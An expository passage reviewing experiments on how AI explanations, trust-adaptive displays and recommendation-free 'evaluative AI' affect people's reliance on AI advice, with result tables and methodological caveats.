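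Explanations did affect people's stated trust, but the direction depended on when people saw the advice. Among those who decided first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the advice immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Researchers who tested only one of these procedures could therefore conclude that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which procedure they used.

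Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a decision were more open to the AI's view afterwards. The tasks may also explain why their result differs from that of Buçinca and colleagues. Looking carefully at a plate can reveal bread that the AI missed, but nobody can tell from a table of grades whether a student will drop out. If this conjecture is right, more thinking helps people reject wrong advice only when it can reveal the mistake. The newer experiment also had weaknesses, since it contained only four wrong predictions and its participants earned nothing for being right.

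### Adapting the display to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, tests whether a system can reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance by changing its display as the user's trust changes.

In the experiments, lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and then learned the right answer. After each decision, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

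Doctors' trust ratings predicted their behaviour well. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5, and reasons why the AI might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this mainly with a simulated AI, but also with a small language model, Llama 3.1, which helped 60 lay people with science questions. Half of these people got the adapted display. The table covers decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

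| | Usual display | Adapted display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Discrimination when trust was low or high | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The discrimination figures are 100% minus the researchers' measure of inappropriate reliance, which is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

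This is some of the better evidence that explanations can help, and it suggests that timing matters. With the simulated AI, adapting explanations to people's trust worked better than always showing supporting explanations or always showing opposing reasons. A ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. Some of the explanations' benefit may therefore come from waiting, since people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

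The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people per display. Ordinary users also seldom learn the right answer after every decision, and they don't rate their trust every minute. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction, their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51), and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

Adapting to a user's trust does not necessarily calibrate it. If a user has high trust because the AI is much more accurate than she is, objections could lead her to reject good advice. A system that tracks trust could also use that information to manipulate people, so Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to tell users about the tracking.

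### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, which he illustrates with two imagined friends who both have good judgment. One, Bluster, always announces an answer and defends it. The other, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When he described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

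Miller argues that most AI systems behave like Bluster, and that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. He proposes that systems offer evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending any. Two-sided explanations also include objections, but they start from an answer the AI has already given. Miller would let people choose which options to examine, much as experts first think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence about each. He intends this for fairly important, infrequent decisions, since exploring the options takes time.

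An early test supported the idea. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked lay people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw evidence about all three price levels but no prediction. The researchers measured how strongly a feature *x* of the house, such as its age, supported a price level *h* by

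$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{\Pr(x\mid h)}{\Pr(x\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

This weight is the logarithm of the ratio that measured how diagnostic it was for repeated answers to agree. A positive weight supports that price level, and a negative weight counts against it.

People who saw evidence about all the options made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw the recommendation. However, they were slightly less likely to choose the AI's answer when it was right. Hiding a recommendation doesn't avoid this problem, because people lose the benefit of a right answer the system could have given them.

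Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four workers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. He scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the truth (1 for above the median and 0 for below). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

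| | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that could request evidence had the setup closest to Miller's proposal and the worst average score, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 0.178, not much better than people without it, which left little room for any display to help. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

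A clearer drawback was that all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people who saw only the recommendation. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, only 57 opened the evidence on both sides every time. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, which may partly explain their better result.
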